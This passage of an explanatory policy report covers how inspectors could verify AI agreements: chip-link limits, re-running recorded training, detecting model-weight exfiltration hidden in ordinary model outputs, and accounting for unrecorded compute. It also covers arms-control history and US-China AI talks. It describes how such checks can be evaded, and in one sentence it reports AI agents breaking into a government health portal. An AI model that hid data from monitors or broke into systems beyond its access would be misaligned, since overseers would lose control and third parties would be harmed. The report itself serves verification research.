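A simpler approach is to make forbidden work impractical. When many groups of chips train one model together, they must repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's internal numbers, which takes far more data than sending a chatbot's answers. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The chips could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without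 needing to see the code.

For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 2 bytes, produces about 200 gigabytes of corrections at a time. If each of the 128 chips writes 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and each token takes 200 bytes with its packaging, the group needs a connection of about 51 megabytes a second. Sending one full set of corrections over that connection would take about 65 minutes. In a training run that needed 10,000 such exchanges, the exchanges alone would take 15 months. Better methods of distributed training could reduce the data that the groups exchange, so inspectors would have to keep revising the limit.

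The groups can also train models separately. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, 128 chips would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 FLOP but seven and a half months to perform 10^24. The limit would therefore help enforce a high cap on training much better than the strict cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could implement the limit with minor changes to existing technology.

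### Re-running random pieces

The Verifier can also repeat part of the work. AI developers already save checkpoints during training. The Prover would also keep the code and data for each interval between checkpoints and give the Verifier hashes of all these records, so that the Prover could not change them later. The Verifier would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the starting checkpoint, and check whether the result matched the checkpoint recorded at the end of the interval. For a model already in use, the Verifier would choose random prompts and check the recorded answers.

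If 1% of the recorded pieces are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one, the same as with missing chips. Cankaya and colleagues give a stricter example, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a record that is 0.1% false. These chances barely depend on the size of the record, so checking a large run can mean repeating very little of it. For a run of 100,000 equal pieces, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the work. These figures assume that a check always recognises a false piece.

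The re-running must happen on machines that neither side can misuse. Baker and colleagues propose a small data centre that both sides protect. The Verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it knows the tests are genuine. The Prover guards the building, supervises the work and controls what leaves. Large amounts of data can go in, but perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail" comes out, which is far too little to contain a stolen model. If a test fails, the Verifier will want more details, and each one could reveal a secret. Human auditors could follow up unexpected findings better than a fixed program, but they would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of physically isolating auditors who volunteer for this, and Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors whose memory the two sides could erase.

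If the Verifier uses the Prover's type of chip in the shared data centre, a hidden fault in that chip could corrupt the test, but a different type may give slightly different results. The Verifier could imitate the Prover's chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs roughly 10,000 times as much as running the chip, so it would suit only very small samples. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version that re-runs recorded blocks inside hardware with confidential computing, which avoids the shared building but still relies on the chip's own security.

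A Prover might also invent a record of training that never happened. The Verifier can make this harder by requiring the run to start from random numbers the Prover did not choose and to process its data in a random order. Baker and colleagues report some experimental support for these defences but say the tests have been limited.

### Rounding differences and hidden messages

Repeating a computation honestly does not always give the same answer. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down each time and gets 100. If it first adds the two small numbers and then adds their sum to 100, it gets 101. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that AI chips can produce such differences even when the same hardware repeats the same computation, because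 the hardware may schedule the steps differently.

A verifier can allow for small differences between runs, but a cheat may be able to hide something within that allowance. *OVIG* (2026) compares the corrections that a model receives during training and bases the allowance on how much honest runs vary. The other option is to remove the variation by fixing the random settings, the software, the chips and the grouping of prompts. Baker and colleagues think this would make inference (running a trained model) exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues say that in 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes a leading model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

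The clearest experimental results concern inference. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how to detect thieves who smuggle a model out of a data centre by hiding information in its ordinary answers. Their checking server re-runs the model with the same random settings and measures how plausible each recorded token is. They tested this on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. Checking an answer is also typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the server already has the whole text and can process it in parallel.

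They estimate that a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200. But Cankaya and colleagues applied the same leakage rate to 200,000 chips running at full capacity and found that a one-terabyte model could escape in under three days. The estimates differ because the larger cluster sends out far more text, so even a tiny fraction of it can hold a lot of data. Judging security therefore requires knowing both the leakage rate and how much traffic leaves the building.

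False alarms also increase with traffic. Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of less than 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their detailed results. If the lower rate applied to each token, the 400 million tokens a second that Cankaya and colleagues assume would produce 40,000 false flags a second. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) proposes a test that combines evidence from many answers and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In trials on four models, the test quickly detected one kind of leak but did not detect some slower leaks within 250 answers. Those leaks might be too slow to steal a whole model but could still carry a short secret.

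Cruder substitutions are easier to detect, such as when a provider secretly swaps in a compressed version of its model. Rinberg and colleagues report that a related method, using 300 tokens of output, gave a compressed model a higher suspicion score than the original more than 99.9% of the time.

Cryptographers can offer a stronger guarantee with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data in it. For language models about the size of Meta's Llama 2, Rinberg and colleagues cite proving times of hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 100 seconds per token, proving a 400-token answer would take about 11 hours. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the memory needed grows with the size of the model and the length of the input. Researchers have also applied such proofs to fine-tuning, which means adjusting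 an already trained model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes publishing fingerprints of the data, the starting model and the result, along with a proof that anyone can check. According to *OVIG*, such proofs still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for routine training of large models.

### Computations that nobody recorded

Re-running can show that a record is true, but it cannot reveal computations that the Prover never recorded. A developer could keep perfect records of its legal work and run a forbidden model on the same chips at night. The Verifier therefore has to check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running.

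Suppose a data centre ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declared one training run of 8×10^24 FLOP. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that run would need about 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for a secret run of about 2.4×10^24 FLOP. But if the developer's software achieved only 31% of the rated speed, the declared run would account for all 7.2 million chip-hours. Both percentages are plausible, since chips can operate anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their rated speed, depending on the task.

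Power meters can help distinguish between these explanations. A Verifier could estimate the number of calculations from the electricity used, or compare the pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared program should produce. Baker and colleagues describe both methods but list many open problems, including how power use relates to the amount of computation. They suggest that the Verifier could also help honest developers make their software more efficient, so that inefficiency would no longer be a good excuse. This could lower a developer's electricity bill, but the developer might not want the Verifier to examine its software.

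Baker and colleagues also outline a memory check. Inspectors' devices would send a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then check that the cluster can return it. A cluster that returned all of it would have had little room for a secret model. The inspectors could use the declared model instead of random data, so that the chips could keep working. The result would apply only to the moment of the check, and the proposal is just a sketch.

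Employees may know about work that left no record. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the Verifier controls, all for the same length of time, so that their employer cannot tell who reported something. There, an engineer could read the company's declaration about her own project and say whether it was true. These visits need no new technology, but they will become less effective if AI systems take over much of the engineering and a secret project needs fewer people.

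### How soon could inspectors use these methods?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) think states could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, though they say the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. They expect inspectors with enough access to manage without much of this technology. A state that let foreign inspectors live in its data centres and read some of its code would need fewer devices. However, the technology is supposed to help states that would refuse such access.

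They also estimated that one type of secure processor, which would monitor an AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant case, could be designed and tested in less than two years. Two years have passed, but the related gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed was still only a design in June 2026. Lack of money may be one reason. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for this type of processor in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware methods in 2025. They conclude that a violator will probably be able to get around all the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

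### Which rules could inspectors check?

Baker and colleagues note that a rule requiring a party to do something is easier to verify than one forbidding it, because under a requirement the party only has to prove that one piece of work took place.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A required safety test | That the developer tested the same model it uses | Whether the test measures the danger |
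| A cap on training size | That no run, recorded or not, exceeded the cap | The margin of error in accounting for chip time |
| A ban on certain training | That the declared data and code are genuine and contain nothing forbidden | Violations that need little computing |
| Limits on automated AI research | What a company's own AI agents are working on | Telling research from other programming |

**A required safety test** suits these methods best. The Prover could run the test under confidential computing and publish a hash of the model. The Verifier could then recompute a random sample of the public service's answers to confirm that customers were using the same model. But if the rule covers every powerful model, inspectors also have to show that no untested model exists, so they again face the problem of unrecorded work.

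How well inspectors could verify **a cap on training size** depends largely on how high the cap is. If they could account for 95% of the work of 100,000 H100s, the unexplained 5% would equal the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about six days, but would need 19 months to exceed one of 10^26. Existing methods are therefore much more promising for the 10^26 thresholds in American state laws than for the draft treaty's 10^24.

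**A ban on certain training** might forbid the use of particular biological data. Once re-running has shown that the declared data are genuine, software in the shared data centre can search all of them. But a small amount of forbidden training could be hidden in the part of the record the Verifier did not check. If only 1 piece in 100,000 is false, 300 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding a false one. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and say their methods might verify a rule covering 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily one covering all of it.

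**Limits on automated AI research** are the hardest to verify. An AI agent that repairs a website and one that designs a better training method both read and write code, and they may use the same model on the same chips. A Verifier could re-run their work and confirm that the record was accurate, but someone would still have to judge what the work was for, as inspectors did with Iraq's fermenters. Capping the total computing that a company's internal agents may use would be easier, but it would also restrict harmless work, and a few important experiments could still fit under the cap.

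### When running a model is also training

Inspectors can enforce a cap on training only if they can distinguish training from use. This was easier when developers trained a model mainly on existing text and then released it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the developer's software scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same kind of computation used to serve customers. Only the later adjustment of the model looks like conventional training.

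Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 FLOP to produce attempts and 3×10^25 to adjust the model. A cap of 5×10^25 would allow this run only if the attempts don't count toward it. Counting them is safer, but inspectors must then work out which of the developer's inference was for training and which was for customers. Limiting the links between chips would not stop the developer from producing attempts, because these are often text, which the slow connections have to let through.

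Reinforcement learning also weakens one defence against invented records, because the Verifier cannot put all the training data in a random order before training if the model produces the data as it learns. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might instead check how the developer generated the data, but they do not claim to have a tested method.

Inspectors also cannot rely on power use to tell training from inference. Scher and Thiergart expect telling them apart to be difficult when a state is trying to deceive inspectors, although temporary access to the code would help. Baker and colleagues regard even a correct label of "training" or "inference" as too crude for most rules, since developers increasingly use one model's answers to train the next. A finished model can also become more capable by using more computing on each question, which a cap on training does not limit.

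Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover inference directly. Inspectors would then need records of ordinary use, including customers' private conversations. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing these records would cost roughly 0.01% as much as running the model, but some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the records for only a few days, or letting large customers keep their own and produce them on request. They would also exempt small customers from these checks, although inspectors would have to investigate a sample to confirm that they were small.

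## Why do states resist being inspected?

For most of history, governments have refused to let monitoring equipment in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states resist inspection because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help an enemy. The paper uses this to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though they could often reach the same balance of power for less money. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

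### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman's model has two rivals. One could secretly develop a weapon, and the other could respond by arming itself or attacking. Under a deal, the second state rewards the first for staying unarmed. The first state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S + k ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the second state could offer, k is the cost of the effort, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if others caught and punished it. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The published formula also discounts future gains.

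Suppose the reward is worth 30, a secret effort costs 1 and the weapon is worth 100. If the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors need at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If the state could work faster and had a 20% chance of success, monitors would need at least a 54% chance.

Security concerns limit how much monitoring a state can accept. The inspecting state may learn from each extra visit or interview where to strike or whom to recruit as a spy, and beyond some point it would gain more from using that information than from keeping the deal. If the host can safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance of detecting cheating, the two states can reach a deal in the first example but not in the second. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

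The trade-off is worst for activities that are small, quick and easily mistaken for civilian work, because inspectors have to look closely and in many places. It is also worse when a state keeps other secrets at the same sites.

### A biodefence laboratory and a data centre

A biodefence laboratory has all of these problems because it has few rooms, fast-growing cultures and ordinary equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to curb a technology's military use without limiting its valuable civilian uses. To show that its work was defensive, the laboratory would have to explain its experiments and their results. This could expose gaps in the country's defences, an objection American negotiators raised in 2001. Inspectors who saw less would learn little about the laboratory's purpose.

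Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could ease the problem by reporting only whether the state complied. But both sides have to trust the monitor to be honest and to keep out spies. The United States reportedly used UNSCOM's inspections to gather intelligence in Iraq, which gave Saddam Hussein a reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even after he had given up his weapons.

A large AI data centre looks easier to inspect because it is hard to hide and, in the United States, usually belongs to a civilian company. But its most valuable secret, the trained model, is stored on the machines that inspectors want to examine. Those machines may also run work for the military or intelligence agencies, and the layout of the power and cooling systems could help a saboteur.

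According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a human inspector without special tools can learn essentially nothing about what a computer is calculating. An inspector at a missile factory could learn a lot just by watching the gate. The two sides in an AI agreement can therefore design the tools to reveal only what the agreement requires, for example by using confidential computing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong also favours proofs that protect a developer's secrets, so the idea has at least some support in China.

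If engineers can make these methods secure against a determined state, the methods will ease the trade-off more for AI than for biodefence, because in biodefence the explanation that would reassure a visitor is often itself secret. Sharing some information about AI may also carry little risk. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries.

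### Agreements that included inspections, and some that didn't need them

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships without admitting foreign inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so outsiders would have needed to look inside to check compliance. The governments knew such inspections could work, because the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks had become, which the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If they had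 exposed the shortage, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Better technology later made some agreements possible without inspections. A proposed freeze on American and Soviet missiles failed in 1964, but by the time of the SALT I agreement in 1972, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the best example of an agreement with intrusive inspections. The missiles it covered were on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed limiting intrusive monitoring to one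 production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the chance of detection was high enough.

These cases fit the theory well, though nobody can measure the severity of the trade-off directly. Historians have to infer it from what officials wrote, and an official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite security. Soviet political leaders concluded that their own military was objecting to inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect Soviet power. The new sensor helped, but the treaty also needed leaders who were willing to overrule their generals. *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible, according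 to the New Books Network.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a broader set of agreements, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the states' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. These findings can help someone design an inspectorate, but they can't explain why states resist one, because the database leaves out treaties that states never concluded.

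States can also withdraw their consent later. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*).

### The inspection that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

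No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has publicly accused both Russia and Iran of breaking it. When chemical attacks continued in Syria after it joined the convention in 2013, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent fact-finding missions with the Syrian government's consent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which had Russia's protection, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody has challenged a state without a patron either.

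A state that requests an inspection also risks getting no proof. The host can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, which gives it time to remove evidence. Suppose the accuser is 70% sure of a violation, and inspectors would find proof of a real one 40% of the time. The chance that they find proof is then only 28%. If they find nothing, the accuser should still think a violation 58% likely, but the accused government will say that the inspectors have cleared it.

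The accuser may also have to reveal a spy or an intercepted message to justify its request, and it can expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return. A public accusation is therefore safer. It requires no proof, and the accuser can repeat it every year. The right to request an inspection may still deter some violators, but the threat has presumably weakened after nearly 30 years without use.

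Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a way around the problem for AI. A new international organisation would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteer. An unexplained anomaly in compute use would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass nobody, much as few travellers feel insulted when an airport scanner selects them for a search.

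Any automatic system for triggering inspections would need to be very accurate. If software checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 checks, it would trigger 52 unnecessary inspections a year. A 1% error rate would raise that to 520. A heatwave that makes the cooling systems work harder, or the launch of a popular product, could look like a secret training run. Inspectors could make fewer visits by first asking for an explanation and then for records, but each step would give a violator more time.

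States would also argue about the trigger before they accepted it. A government that fears espionage will want a high threshold, and one that knows the threshold can try to stay just below it. An undeclared site may supply no data. Automatic triggers would avoid the political damage of an accusation but move much of the dispute to the negotiations over the software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work and do not discuss whether an AI treaty is politically achievable. Their proposal looks more promising for sites that states have already agreed to monitor than for gaining access to a site that a government wants to keep closed.

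### What happens after detection?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay that a government that expects its violation to be detected may still cheat if it thinks the rest of the world will do little about it. For example, if a violation has a 90% chance of being detected, and a detected violation has a 20% chance of drawing a serious response, the violator faces an 18% chance of punishment. Better sensors could raise that to 20% at most. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that the other state responds whenever it detects cheating.

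Evidence of a violation is often ambiguous, and the cheated state may hesitate to respond because it wants to protect a trade deal or spare its leaders the embarrassment of having trusted the violator. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States usually avoids acting on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

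The end of the INF Treaty partly supports this complaint. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States responded five years later by leaving the treaty, which also freed Russia from it. A state that can punish violations only by abandoning the agreement may reasonably tolerate small ones.

A delayed response to a violation could do more harm with AI, because copies of a model are hard to eliminate. UNSCOM could demolish Iraq's weapons plant at Al Hakam, but a government cannot be sure that a rival has deleted every copy of a forbidden model. States would therefore need to agree on responses to earlier warning signs, such as unexplained chip purchases or a refusal to admit inspectors. They could start with a pause in work at the site and move on to chip sanctions. Responding early also means acting on weaker evidence,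 and Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Any serious limit on frontier AI would have to include the United States and China, which so far have agreed mostly to talk. The talks grew out of a May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which Trump calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

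In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, but he did not propose that either side inspect the other.

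VOA (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November and that senior officials were still contacting one another directly. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

These details matter because someone may want to check whether a warning is true. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The US government could use the channel to say the break-in was an accident. China would have little reason to believe this without seeing some of the company's records, and those records might reveal how the agents worked. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes consultation and review after an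 incident, involving technical officials and industry representatives. That would be a modest form of verification, and both governments would have an interest in making it work.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously (reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA reported that no written statement included this agreement. Without a text, nobody can say which decisions it covers, so it is not yet a verifiable norm. China's official news agency quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain under human control.

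Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it". China pledged more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but announced no limit on its own developers. Days before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the next meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

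### The calls to pace AI development

Many people who build frontier AI systems want their governments to go further. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The request is modest in that it did not demand an immediate halt, but limits on automated research are among the hardest for inspectors to check.

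In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for coordination among companies and then among governments in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep that lead as large as possible.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead over China in AI will feel large enough for the United States to slow down. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She writes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. If she is right, a policy of getting further ahead before slowing down could postpone the slowdown indefinitely.

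Verification would change Amodei's calculation. If the United States leads by six months and slows down alone, it can give up at most six months before China catches up. If both countries slow down and monitors would expose a Chinese breach within two months, the United States risks about two months of its lead, however long the slowdown lasts. This assumes that the United States knows the size of its lead and responds to a breach at once. China would need the same assurance about American companies, and because it is behind, it may suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep it there.

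### Do the tools or the politics come first?

Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly says that verification tools would let the two countries pace development without naively trusting each other. On this view, leaders reject limits partly because nobody can show them how the limits would work.

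Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* treats political willingness as the first obstacle. Both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it, and at present they do not seem to be. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and if he is right, even a perfect chip monitor would go unused.

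History partly supports both views. Satellites came before SALT I and helped make it possible, while the INF inspections depended on the Soviet leadership changing its position. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how monitoring technology and political will can develop together. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but a long dispute over how to measure the explosions delayed its ratification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. They then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for AI.

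A group of Chinese and Western researchers has proposed a way to begin. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, draws on past cooperation and discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each side could check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, an embedded evaluator would count as oversight, a cryptographic record of a computation as proof, and devices that monitor a data centre's chips as infrastructure. The researchers acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

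They also want research on verification methods that both countries can trust, since neither is likely to rely on the other's devices. The Institute for Progress similarly recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) suggests starting with an easier step, sharing some information about emerging threats and about how to test for dangerous capabilities.

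Joint research looks like the best use of the current talks, because neither country has to slow down or open a sensitive site to take part. It won't make either leader want a treaty, but political attitudes can change within weeks of a disaster, while many of the verification tools need years of work. If governments wait until they want an agreement to start developing them, they may have to settle for one that covers only what satellites and spies can see.

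### Could weak verification be worse than none?

Early verification tools will be imperfect, and a government that trusts them too much may relax its own defences. A clean report can also protect a violator, because anyone who is still suspicious then has to dispute the inspectors' findings. If UNSCOM had stopped looking after its team wrongly cleared Al Hakam in 1994, that inspection would have done more harm than good.

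Defenders of imperfect verification reply that it makes cheating slower and more expensive. A violator who has to hide may need to use smaller sites, fewer staff and worse equipment. In the earlier example, if hiding cut the chance of success in each period from 20% to 10%, the detection rate needed to deter the violator would fall from 54% to 22%. Inspections can therefore help prevent cheating even if they never catch anyone.

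But this works only if governments know how weak the checks are. An inspectorate that reports finding no violation should also say which sites it could not enter and how likely it was to miss a violation. Governments would then have good reason to keep stockpiling vaccines and watching their rivals by other means.
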